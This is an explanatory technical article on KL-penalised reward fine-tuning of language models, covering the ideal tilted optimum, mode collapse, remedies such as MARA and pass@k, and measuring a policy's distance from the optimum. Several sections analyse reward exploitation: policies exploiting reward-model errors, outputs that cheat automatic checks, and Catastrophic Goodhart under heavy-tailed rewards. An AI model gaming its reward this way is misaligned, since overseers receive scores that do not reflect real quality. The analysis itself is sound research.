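# Why trained neural policies miss the theoretical optimum of reward fine-tuning

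## What is the ideal optimum, and what does it mean to miss it?

Reward fine-tuning is a late stage in the training of a large language model. The model generates outputs in response to prompts, a scoring function scores each output, and an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers train a model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and then optimise the language model against the reward model's ratings. In work on mathematics and code, an automatic check of the answer often replaces the reward model.

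The standard objective also penalises the model for moving away from where it started. This problem has an exact solution that fits on one line, but networks trained by gradient steps on sampled outputs do not reach it. The difference bears on the practical worries that fine-tuned models produce less varied text and that their scores rise without their answers getting better.

### The objective

Researchers call a language model a *policy* when they treat it as a probability distribution over outputs for a given prompt. Here π(y) is the probability of output y given the prompt, which the notation omits, and r(y) is the reward for that output. The *reference policy*, π_ref, is the frozen model that fine-tuning starts from.

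The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution is from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log( p(y) / q(y) )

KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is asymmetric because it averages over samples from the first distribution. *Reverse KL* averages over the trained policy's samples, while *forward KL* averages over samples from the target or the reference.

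The objective is then

J(π) = E[r(y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation is over outputs drawn from π. The penalty strength β sets how much reward one nat of divergence from the reference costs. (Conventions differ. In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025), β multiplies the reward, so a large β there means a weak penalty.)

The penalty guards against what Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call distribution collapse. Without the penalty, the policy that maximises expected reward puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output, or on the tied outputs if several share the top score. Neither better exploration nor a perfect reward would prevent this, because the unpenalised objective gives no reward for variety itself. They also list reports of a milder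 form, in which samples become less fluent and less diverse, from translation, summarisation, story generation, dialogue and code generation.

### The maximiser

*EXACT* (2026) derives the solution with a Lagrange multiplier. Treat each π(y) as a number that one may set freely, subject only to the numbers summing to one, and set the derivative to zero:

r(y) − β( log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1 ) + λ = 0

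Here λ is the multiplier for the sum constraint. Solving for π(y) gives something proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β), and the constraint fixes the constant:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

For β > 0 the objective is strictly concave in π, so the maximiser π* is unique. This π* is the *ideal optimum*, or tilted distribution, which is the reference reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

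Dividing the formula for one output's probability by the formula for another's cancels Z. The ratio of their probabilities under π* is therefore their ratio under the reference, times the exponential of their reward difference divided by β. So two outputs with equal rewards keep the same ratio they had before fine-tuning. If rewards are finite, π* gives nonzero probability to exactly the same outputs as the reference does.

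Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs, a, b and c, with reference probabilities 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6 and rewards 1, 1 and 0. At β = 0.5, the factor for a reward of 1 is e², about 7.39, so the unnormalised weights are 2.22, 0.74 and 0.60, and their sum Z is 3.56. Dividing by Z gives optimal probabilities of about 0.62, 0.21 and 0.17. The probabilities of a and b have roughly doubled and kept their 3:1 ratio, while the probability of c has fallen from 0.6 to 0.17.

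### What the optimality gap measures

A second derivation takes three lines and yields more. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, start from the logarithm of the optimum:

log π*(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

Substituting this into the divergence from any policy π to π* gives

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − E[r(y)]/β + log Z

and multiplying by β and rearranging gives

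J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π, and the second is zero only at π = π*. So the best attainable score is β log Z, and

J(π*) − J(π) = β KL(π‖π*)

The left side is the *optimality gap*. The same identity holds when averaged over prompts. Maximising penalised reward is thus the same problem as minimising the reverse KL divergence to one fixed target, even though that target does not appear in the objective. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs* concludes that reward minus penalty is a sensible metric for comparing training methods, because it measures distance from the optimum up to a constant and a scale.

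Here are five policies for the running example, with β = 0.5.

| Policy | a | b | c | Expected reward | KL from reference | J | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.400 | 0.234 |
| Ideal optimum | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.634 | 0 |
| b missing | 0.83 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.515 | 0.119 |
| c missing | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.542 | 0.092 |
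| Only a | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.398 | 0.236 |

A policy that collapses onto a single good answer scores about the same as one that was never trained. The policy without c gets more reward than the optimum but still has a gap, because the penalty for its extra divergence outweighs the extra reward. A trained policy can therefore miss π* by pursuing reward too far as well as by not pursuing it far enough.

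The policy without b has the same expected reward as the optimum, to two decimal places, even though it never produces b, one of the two good answers. Its gap is modest because reverse KL averages over the answers the policy does produce, so omitting one increases it only moderately. Forward KL from the optimum to that policy would be infinite, since the optimum produces b about a fifth of the time and the policy never does.

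The identity also has a version for sequential decisions, such as a language model writing one token at a time. *Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) proves that the gap in these problems equals the penalty strength times the expected sum, over all steps, of the KL divergence between the policy's choice at that step and the optimal choice. The expectation is over the situations the policy itself reaches, which for text are the prompt plus the tokens so far. Small errors in next-token probabilities therefore add up over a long response, but errors after openings the policy never writes don't add to the gap.

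### The Bayesian reading

In the best-known interpretation of this mathematics for language models, Korbak and colleagues treat π_ref as a prior distribution over texts and exp(r(y)/β) as the strength of the evidence for text y. Bayes' rule then gives π* as the posterior. Their appendix assumes rewards of zero or below, so that exp(r(y)) can be the probability that a yes-or-no optimality variable is "yes" given y. If the reward is the log probability that a text is inoffensive, the posterior at β = 1 is the original model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Under this interpretation, penalised reinforcement learning is *variational inference*, a standard technique that searches a family of distributions for the one closest to a posterior that is too hard to compute.

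The underlying algebra is older. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the proof and notes that it already appears in the literature on control as inference, citing Levine (2018), and that it matches the basic proof that justifies variational inference.

Korbak and colleagues add a distinction between defining the desired distribution and approximating it. Variational training is one way to approximate it. Another is to leave the model unchanged and discard unacceptable samples until it generates an acceptable one. Either step can fail on its own. A developer may specify a target that does not capture the preferences, or training may not approximate the target well enough.

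Their wider conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models, is more contestable, but the identity does not depend on it. They also concede that the Bayesian view does not explain a finding by Bai and colleagues (2022), that expected reward grows roughly with the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model throughout RLHF training. The posterior describes an endpoint and does not by itself determine the path that training takes. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) restates the result with the needed qualification that training with a KL penalty approaches variational Bayesian inference "as it converges".

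### What the derivation takes for granted

The formula for π* rests on three idealisations, and real training satisfies none of them exactly.

The derivation lets the maximiser choose any distribution, treating each π(y) as a separate number. A neural network computes the probabilities of every output for every prompt from the same parameters, so they cannot all vary independently. Korbak and colleagues note that the posterior may lie outside the set of distributions that a parametric language model can represent. Han and colleagues' theory requires realizability, the assumption that some setting of the parameters reproduces π* exactly. When this assumption fails, the identity still gives the gap for any policy the network can represent, but the smallest attainable gap is greater than zero.

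The formula also uses exact expectations, since the sum in Z runs over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible responses of 100 tokens, and a training run samples only a tiny fraction of them.

Finally, the ideal optimum assumes that the search reaches the maximum. The objective is strictly concave over distributions but generally not over network parameters, and training stops after a finite number of steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) organises the theory of deep learning around a similar division between approximation theory, which concerns which functions a network can represent efficiently, and optimisation theory, which concerns when and why training reaches useful solutions. A formula for π* does not establish that a network can represent it efficiently or that training will reach it.

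### One step of actual training

In each training step, the current policy, or a recent copy of it, generates one or more responses to each prompt in a batch. The reward model or the automatic check scores every response. The algorithm computes an *advantage* for each response, which is its reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward for that prompt. The optimiser takes a gradient step that raises the log probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers that of responses with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The cycle then repeats with fresh samples.

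The simplest version is REINFORCE, which follows the gradient of expected reward estimated from samples. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) identifies high variance as its main weakness: two batches from the same policy can yield quite different gradients. The two other algorithms that recur in this literature differ mainly in their baselines. According to *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains a second network alongside the policy to predict the value of a partly written response, and uses those predictions to compute an advantage for every token. It also clips the update, which removes any benefit from moving a token's probability beyond a set distance in one round. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and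 uses their average reward as the baseline. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation, but a variant called Dr. GRPO removes this step because it biases the gradient.

Training also estimates the KL penalty from sampled tokens instead of summing over all possible outputs. In the usual PPO recipe for RLHF, each sampled token receives a reward of −β times the log ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the reference, and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

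In the running example, suppose the first step draws four outputs from the reference and gets c, a, c, c. The rewards are 0, 1, 0, 0, with an average of 0.25, so a receives an advantage of 0.75 and each c receives −0.25. The penalty contributes nothing yet, because the policy still equals the reference. The step raises the probability of a and lowers that of c, as it should. But the batch doesn't include b, which would have scored as well as a. Four draws from the reference miss b about two times in three. The ratio of a to b therefore rises above the three to one that the optimum preserves. Later steps can restore it through the penalty, but only if b keeps appearing in the samples.

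### Two distinctions

An *effect of the objective* is a property of the ideal optimum itself, such as the fall of c from 0.60 to 0.17, so perfect training would reproduce it. An *effect of training* is a property of the trained policy that the optimum lacks, such as the complete loss of b in the third row of the table. The two need different fixes, since changing β or the reward changes the optimum, while larger batches, a different optimiser or more steps change how closely training approaches it.

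Researchers disagree about what causes the loss of variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes it to the maximisation of expected reward itself, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning. Korbak and colleagues argue that the penalty turns the problem into matching a distribution, which explains why fine-tuned models stay diverse. Both views are consistent with the formula. The penalty rules out strict collapse, but a weak penalty can still leave some outputs with almost no probability. The optimum gives c a probability of 0.17 at β = 0.5, but less than one in ten thousand at β = 0.1.

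A failure in training can also look like a flaw in the objective. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026) studies a model with two clusters of behaviour, one old and one new, and a target that contains both. The reverse-KL objective retains the old cluster at its optimum. But a finite batch may contain no examples of the old cluster, and the resulting updates can resemble those of training on new data alone, which drives the old cluster's share to zero. Mixing old samples back in, with suitable weights, fixes this sampling failure without changing the objective. The analysis covers mixtures of simple distributions, which are far from a working language model, but it illustrates a general problem, that someone who looked only at the final policy could easily blame the objective for a sampling failure.

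We also distinguish two kinds of harm. *Diversity loss* is a fall in the variety of outputs, measured by entropy, by how many distinct good answers the model still covers, or by its success over many attempts. *Reward exploitation* is a rise in the *proxy reward* (the score that training maximises) that leaves the *true reward* (the quality the score is meant to represent) unchanged or lower. Lambert calls the reward signal in RLHF "at best a proxy objective", and Korbak and colleagues warn that models optimised against a reward model can exploit its errors.

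Suppose the reward model rates b as good, but b's true reward is 0. The ideal optimum still raises the probability of b from 0.10 to 0.21. This is reward exploitation, and better training would not remove it because it comes from the objective. The policy without b has a gap of 0.119 and less variety than the optimum, but its true reward is higher, at 0.83 compared with 0.62. If b is actually a good answer, the same policy has lost it and gained nothing in exchange. The gap is 0.119 in both cases because the identity contains only the proxy reward.

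## How much lost diversity and reward exploitation does the optimum itself contain?

The comparison has to start with what π* itself looks like. Written as a formula, the ratio rule for two outputs is

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] × exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β )

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) use the ratio to argue that the optimal policy has little variety under common settings. Mode collapse here means that a policy concentrates on one or a few of several good outputs.

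### Near-ties and exact ties

Under the optimum, the ratio of two outputs' probabilities depends exponentially on the difference in their rewards. If the reference produces two outputs equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, the optimum at β = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues call a commonly used value, makes the higher-reward output about 10^43 times as likely as the other. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus does not help, because that optimum contains the same exponential.

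Suppose that in the running example b earns 1.1 instead of 1. At β = 0.5 the optimum still favours a, by about 2.5 to 1, because a is three times as likely under the reference. At β = 0.01 it favours b by about 7,300 to 1. The two are equally likely only at β ≈ 0.09, where the reward difference divided by β equals the logarithm of the ratio of their reference probabilities. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the same calculation on a toy policy over 100 tokens, with two good regions that had rewards of 0.75 and 1. The higher-reward one was rarer under the reference. The formula predicted that the preference would switch at β ≈ 0.132, and it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

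*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the same optimum but concludes the opposite, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because every output keeps a nonzero probability. The premise is correct, but a nonzero probability can be so small, such as 10^-43, that no one will ever sample the output.

When two responses have exactly the same reward, the optimum keeps the ratio of their probabilities under the reference model. This matters most in mathematics and code, where an automatic check typically gives every correct answer a reward of 1 and every other answer 0. If the reference is fifteen times as likely to produce one correct proof as another, so is the optimum. Changing the penalty strength β doesn't affect this ratio, though lowering it makes wrong answers less likely.

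In this case, the optimum removes the wrong answers and keeps the reference's relative probabilities among the correct ones, so no variety among correct answers is lost. At low β, however, the optimum can discard an answer that the reference produced often and that was almost as good as the best.

### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

A rival diagnosis blames reverse KL, which has a reputation for settling on one peak of a distribution and ignoring the others. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues along these lines that researchers have neglected other divergences as a remedy for lost diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the reputation comes from fitting restrictive families, such as a single bell curve, to targets with several peaks. A sufficiently flexible family can match the whole target under either direction of KL. They also derive the optimum for a forward-KL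 penalty:

π_fwd(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. Outputs with equal rewards again keep their reference ratio, so changing the direction of the penalty does nothing for ties.

Forward KL does help with near-ties, though. With b's reward at 1.1 and β = 0.01, the forward-KL optimum assigns a probability of about 3% to a, while the reverse-KL optimum assigns it about 0.01%. The choice of divergence therefore affects how much diversity the optimum keeps, but it can't correct an imbalance between equally good answers.

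### Changing the reward to change the optimum

GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), which uses the ratio formula in reverse. The developer sets a threshold τ for a good output. Within each batch, the algorithm picks an anchor z, the output above the threshold that the reference finds most likely. Every output y above the threshold then receives a new reward,

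r̄(y) = r(z) + β( log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y) )

while outputs below the threshold keep their old one. The rarer a good output is under the reference, the larger its bonus. Substituting r̄ into the formula for π* cancels π_ref(y), which leaves every good output with the same weight, π_ref(z) exp(r(z)/β). In the running example at β = 0.5, the anchor is a, b's reward rises from 1 to 1.55, and the optimum becomes 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12.

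Adding an entropy bonus to the KL penalty also brings equally rewarded outputs closer to equal probability. With a bonus of strength η, the optimum is proportional to π_ref(y)^(β/(β+η)) exp(r(y)/(β+η)). But the exponent on π_ref is below 1, so it flattens the reference distribution over all strings, and for a language model a vast number of those are gibberish.

In the simplest test of MARA, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had to generate a random integer that was either 1 or 2, and both answers earned the same reward. Across several penalty strengths and random seeds, all but one of the runs with ordinary rewards ended up giving only one of the two answers. Many MARA runs gave both in nearly equal proportions, and MARA matched ordinary training on correctness.

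The optimum explains only part of that collapse. It preserves the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so a policy that writes only 1s has departed from π* unless the base model almost never wrote a 2. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, the answer the base model preferred. But the optimum favours 1 in every run, so it cannot explain any that settled on 2.

A second experiment trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts against one reward model and also scored the results with another. RLOO, a relative of REINFORCE that uses the other samples' average reward as its baseline, scored 1.28 on the other model. MARA scored 1.45 with a reverse-KL penalty and 1.60 with a forward-KL penalty, with standard errors of about 0.1. The average number of functionally distinct answers was 3.88 with RLOO, 4.14 with reverse-KL MARA and 4.62 with forward-KL MARA. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only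 the forward-KL gain clearly exceeds the noise. Diversity measured by similarity of meaning did not improve. It was 0.220 in the base model, 0.192 after RLOO and 0.186 to 0.193 after MARA.

In drug discovery, MARA increased the number of distinct high-scoring molecules by about 4% at the lower of two score thresholds and 11 to 13% at the higher one. Broader structural variety stayed about the same. These results suggest that a theoretically better target brings modest gains once a real model has to learn it.

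### No penalty at all

*Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) notes that some recent methods for reasoning training omit the KL penalty so that the policy can move further from the reference. Without the penalty, any distribution over the top-scoring outputs maximises the objective. In the running example, a policy that always answers a is optimal, and so is one that splits evenly between a and b. Ties for the top score are normal under a pass-or-fail check, because all passing outputs receive the same reward.

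This differs from what happens as β shrinks towards zero. For any positive β there is one optimum, and as β falls it approaches the reference restricted to the top-scoring outputs, here 0.75 for a and 0.25 for b. Dropping b from that split lowers the objective by only 0.29β, or about 0.0003 units of reward at β = 0.001, and sampling noise can easily hide a difference that small. At β = 0, dropping b doesn't lower the objective at all, and the optimality gap is just the shortfall in reward. The objective then no longer determines how varied the correct answers are, so their variety depends on the starting point and the path of training.

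### Does expected reward itself cause collapse?

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* makes a stronger claim, that collapse is inevitable whatever the exploration strategy, regularisation or optimiser. Its proof considers a policy that chooses directly among a list of outcomes. The policy stores one number per outcome, its logit, and the *softmax* function exponentiates and normalises the logits to give probabilities. Training follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps. The ratio of outcomes i and j then changes according to

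d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

where a_i is the advantage of i over the current average reward. Each outcome's own probability multiplies its update. Of two equally good outcomes, the likelier one therefore grows faster, which makes it likelier still.

The running example at β = 0 confirms that this feedback occurs, even without sampling noise. If we solve the equation starting from the reference probabilities, the ratio of a to b rises from 3:1 to 8:1 by the time c has fallen to 10%, and to 24:1 by the time c has fallen to 1%. Contrary to the paper's claim, the growth is not exponential. The advantage of both good answers equals the remaining probability of c, so the drift slows as the policy improves.

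The choice of optimiser does matter, because the multiplier comes from taking gradient steps in the logits. *Natural gradient* ascent instead measures the size of a step by how much the output distribution changes. Under that rule the log ratio changes at the rate a_i − a_j, so a and b, whose rewards are tied, stay at 3:1. The paper's abstract says that the log ratio evolves linearly in the reward difference, which describes the natural gradient. Both rules maximise the same objective but end at different optima, so for tied rewards the collapse is an effect of training.

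The theorem also does not cover training with a KL penalty, because it applies only if the objective "remains expected return", and the penalty changes the objective. With the penalty, π* is the only policy that gives every outcome some probability and has a zero gradient, and it keeps a and b at 3:1.

The proposed fix, *inverse probability scaling*, divides each outcome's reward by its current probability, estimated from its frequency in the sampled group. This cancels the multiplier. Without a KL penalty, training then settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward, so the running example would end at half a and half b. On a two-dimensional grid with several equally good goals, GRPO concentrated on one of them, while the scaled version covered them all and cut the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement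 was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

Making probability proportional to reward is an odd target for text, because a million outputs with a reward of 0.01 would together receive a hundred times the probability of a hundred outputs with a reward of 1. The method also works only when outcomes, such as final answers, recur within a group. Long free-form responses almost never repeat, so they would all get the same scaling.

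### Rewarding success over several attempts

Another way to change the optimum is to reward *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Matrenok and colleagues show that with pass-or-fail rewards and a KL penalty, the optimum keeps the familiar exponential form but replaces β with a value that depends on the prompt:

β_eff = β / ( k(1 − p*)^(k−1) )

Here p* is the optimal policy's own success probability on that prompt. It solves

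k(1 − p*)^(k−1) = β log( p*(1 − p_ref) / (p_ref(1 − p*)) )

where p_ref is the reference's success probability.

In the running example, the reference succeeds 40% of the time. With β = 0.5 and k = 4, the pass@k optimum has a success rate of p* ≈ 0.56, so β_eff ≈ 1.5, while the single-attempt optimum succeeds 83% of the time. On a hard prompt, where the reference succeeds 1% of the time, the same settings give p* ≈ 0.24 and β_eff ≈ 0.29, while the single-attempt optimum succeeds 7% of the time. The pass@k objective therefore raises the success rate less than the single-attempt objective on prompts the model already handles, and more on the rest.

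Pass@k preserves the range of problems that the model can solve, but it does not equalize the probabilities of the correct answers to any one prompt. Those answers all earn the same reward, so a and b keep their 3:1 ratio, and the extra variety on the easy prompt consists of wrong answers.

These are the optima for the running example at β = 0.5, except where the table gives another value.

| Objective | a | b | c |
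|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, for comparison | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Reward with reverse-KL penalty | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Reward with forward-KL penalty | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Reverse-KL penalty plus entropy bonus (η = 0.5) | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| MARA with reverse-KL penalty | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| pass@4 with reverse-KL penalty | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.44 |
| Reward alone (β = 0) | any split | any split | 0 |

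### Is collapse a fault?

Some alignment researchers, responding to Korbak and colleagues, dispute that a policy with zero entropy is a failure. They argue that a system that has to act should choose whatever looks best given its beliefs, and the best choice is seldom random. If a developer wants ten different attempts at a problem, the reward should reflect that, for instance by crediting a solution only when the earlier attempts failed. They consider staying near a distribution learned from web text a crude substitute for specifying the right reward. The pass@k objective partly provides such a reward.

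The argument seems right if the reward captures what the developer wants. Defenders of the penalty doubt that rewards for complex tasks will ever be that good, and they value staying close to the reference as protection against bad feedback.

### Exploitation at the optimum

The exponential that magnifies small differences in quality also magnifies errors in the proxy reward. If the proxy scores one output 0.5 too high, then at β = 0.1 the error multiplies that output's probability relative to other outputs by about 150 at the optimum.

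When rewards lie between 0 and 1, Z is at least 1, so no output's probability can grow by more than a factor of exp(1/β). This bound limits the damage. It is 7.4 at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1, but at β = 0.001 it is too large to offer any protection.

The rule about ties, though a drawback for diversity, helps limit reward exploitation. An output that tricks an automatic check earns the same reward as an honest solution, so the optimum keeps the two in the same ratio as the reference does. If the reference solves a problem honestly 40% of the time and cheats once in a million attempts, about one in 400,000 passing answers at the optimum is a cheat. If the problem is so hard that the reference solves it honestly only once in ten million attempts, and it cheats at the same rate as before, ten elevenths of the passing answers are cheats.

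MARA removes this safeguard. GX-Chen and colleagues describe the method as selectively reducing the KL regularisation on high-scoring outputs. If b's true reward is 0, MARA's optimum produces b 44% of the time, compared with 21% under the ordinary objective. The gains on a second reward model in the chat experiment suggest that the reduced regularisation did little harm there.

Rewards without an upper limit can make the KL penalty fail completely. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, policies exist with arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference. If the true reward is also light-tailed,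 the extreme proxy rewards come from the error, and the true reward of these policies approaches a value no higher than the reference's.

The proof raises the total probability of all outputs scoring above a threshold t to c/t and scales down the rest. Since those outputs score at least t, they contribute at least c to the average reward. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) log( (c/t)/q ), where q was their original probability. Suppose q = 1/t³ and c = 10. At t = 1,000, the policy gains at least about 10 units of reward with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. At t = 1,000,000, the same gain requires only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, q = exp(−t), it requires about 10 nats however high the threshold.

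For a heavy-tailed reward, Z is infinite at every β, so the optimum doesn't exist and every policy is infinitely far from the best attainable score. Kwa and colleagues therefore don't predict that training will find the low-KL exploits. The outcome depends on training dynamics, and they think it more likely that reward and divergence will both grow without limit, which might also increase true reward.

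With light tails, by contrast, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded gain in reward. If the error is also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimum's true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. This can fail without independence, even if the error averages zero at every level of quality. Suppose true quality follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and only outputs with quality between −1 and 1 have errors, with a standard deviation of 2. Extreme proxy scores then come almost entirely from middling outputs with large errors, so selecting for higher scores eventually stops improving quality.

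To find out which case applies, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models. Starling 7B-alpha's scores on 16,000 responses by a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, hence light-tailed, though its scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores. A policy that produced the highest-scoring sequence they found 1% of the time would gain only about 0.02 units of reward for 13 nats of KL divergence, a very small gain for that much divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the space, and both models are small by current standards, so this is weak evidence about the reward models that developers use now. Light tails also don't explain over-optimisation, in which true reward falls as training continues, as other researchers have observed. Kwa and colleagues attribute this to a dependence between errors and quality, since the outputs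 that a reward model overrates most may be bad for the same reasons that it overrates them.

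## How can the distance between a trained policy and the optimum be measured?

In the running example π* is a list of three numbers. For a real language model nobody can compute it, and the difficulty sits in a single term of the formula for the reverse KL:

KL(π‖π*) = E[ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β ] + log Z

The expectation is easy to estimate by averaging over outputs sampled from the trained policy. The normalising constant Z is a sum over every possible output and differs between prompts.

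Z is also the average of exp(r(y)/β) over the reference's outputs, so it can be estimated from reference samples, but a few rare outputs can dominate that average. Suppose the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, a solution earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, and β is 0.05. Then exp(r(y)/β) is e^20, about 485 million, for a solution and 1 for any other output, so Z is about 486 and log Z is about 6.2. A thousand reference samples will almost certainly contain no solution, which gives an estimate of 0 for log Z. The untrained reference would then appear to be at the optimum, although it is about 6.2 nats away.

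### What to hold equal

Reward minus penalty is enough to rank two policies at the same β, so log Z is not needed. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) describes another common comparison, in which researchers plot each method's expected reward against its KL divergence from the reference and prefer the method with the higher curve. No method can rise above the curve traced by the ideal optima as β varies.

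The choice of β can change which policy has the smaller gap to the optimum. Suppose one policy never gives the wrong answer c, with probabilities (0.75, 0.25, 0) for answers a, b and c, and another never gives the good answer b, with probabilities (0.83, 0, 0.17). At β = 0.5 the policy without c has the smaller gap. Above β ≈ 0.6 it has the larger gap, because it diverges more from the reference policy and a higher β penalizes that divergence more.

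Compared with the best policy at the same KL from the reference, the policy without c has no shortfall, because it earns the maximum reward of 1 and no policy can earn that with less divergence. The policy without b earns 0.83 at a divergence of 0.63 nats, where the best policy earns 0.93. A comparison at equal KL can therefore detect wasted divergence, but it can't detect that a policy has overshot the optimum for its own β. Checking whether training reached its stated target requires a comparison at fixed β.

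### The identity for equal reward

Holding the proxy reward equal gives the most direct reading of wasted divergence. Write the formula for KL(π‖π*) twice, once for the trained policy and once for π* itself, whose distance is zero. Subtracting the second from the first removes log Z:

KL(π‖π*) = KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π*‖π_ref) − ( E_π[r] − E_π*[r] )/β

This step appears inside a proof by Yang and colleagues. If the policy and the optimum earn the same expected reward, the last term vanishes, which leaves

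KL(π‖π_ref) = KL(π‖π*) + KL(π*‖π_ref)

A policy's distance from the optimum equals its KL minus the smallest KL that can achieve the same reward. In the running example, the policy without b has the same success rate as the optimum, 83%. Its KL is about 0.63 nats and the optimum's is 0.39, so its distance from π* is 0.24 nats. Here, π* is the optimum with the same reward as the policy, so its β may differ from the β that the developers set.

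The identity is useful even when nobody can sample from π*. If two trained policies earn the same reward, but one has a KL divergence of 30 nats from the reference policy and the other has 20, the first is at least 10 nats from the optimum. The comparison does not show how far the second is from the optimum, and it may also be far away. It also does not show what caused the first policy's excess divergence. The policy could have stopped giving a particular answer, or changed its style in a way that the reward ignores.

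When the KL penalty is weak, two policies that nearly coincide on a plot of reward against KL can still be very different distributions. Yang and colleagues prove that if a policy's reward is ε below the optimum's and its KL is no higher, its distance from the optimum is at most ε/β, where β is the weight of the penalty. A reward shortfall of 0.01 allows a distance of up to 0.02 nats at β = 0.5, but up to 10 nats at β = 0.001.

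### Bounding log Z from both sides

To get an absolute distance, one has to estimate log Z after all. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, do this with a lower and an upper bound. For any policy q, define the weight

w(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / q(y)

The average of log w over samples from q is log Z − KL(q‖π*), a lower bound on log Z. The average over samples from π* is log Z + KL(π*‖q), an upper bound. The gap between them is the sum of the reverse and forward KL. Averaging w over a batch of K outputs before taking the logarithm tightens both bounds, provided that one output in the batch for the upper bound comes from π*. Once log Z is estimated accurately, each KL is the difference between log Z and the corresponding average of log w.

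Sequential Monte Carlo makes the batches more efficient. The algorithm generates K outputs in parallel, one token at a time. Another trained network, the *twist function*, estimates the average value of exp(r/β) over completions of a partial output. At intervals, the algorithm copies promising partial outputs and drops unpromising ones. A bad twist function loosens the bounds but does not invalidate them, because the final weights use the real reward. Multiplying the reference's next-token probabilities by the twist function also gives a new policy, which can be evaluated like any other.

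Zhao and colleagues compared six trained policies on three small tasks. In the first, a TinyStories model with 33 million parameters continued "Once upon a time, there was a", and the target was the model's own distribution reweighted by a classifier's probability that the story is toxic. In the second, GPT-2 Medium continued "I bought this", and the target was its distribution reweighted towards one-star reviews. Both targets are ideal optima at β = 1 for a reward equal to the log of the classifier's probability. The third task was to write 15 tokens that lead into a given 10-token continuation, with results averaged over 2,000 continuations.

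PPO minimises the reverse KL, while distributional policy gradient (DPG) minimises the forward KL. The other four policies come from different ways of training the twist function, including the paper's own method, contrastive twist learning. Each cell gives the reverse KL and then the forward KL, in nats.

| Method | Toxic stories | One-star reviews | Infilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.98 / 1.32 | 1.04 / 0.87 | 19.4 / 14.1 |
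| DPG | 1.09 / 1.12 | 0.72 / 0.57 | 13.3 / 4.9 |
| Contrastive twist learning | 1.11 / 1.07 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 23.9 / 8.9 |
| Soft Q-learning | 1.52 / 1.42 | 0.94 / 0.81 | 31.4 / 15.0 |
| SIXO | 1.71 / 1.98 | 0.73 / 0.59 | 20.3 / 7.4 |
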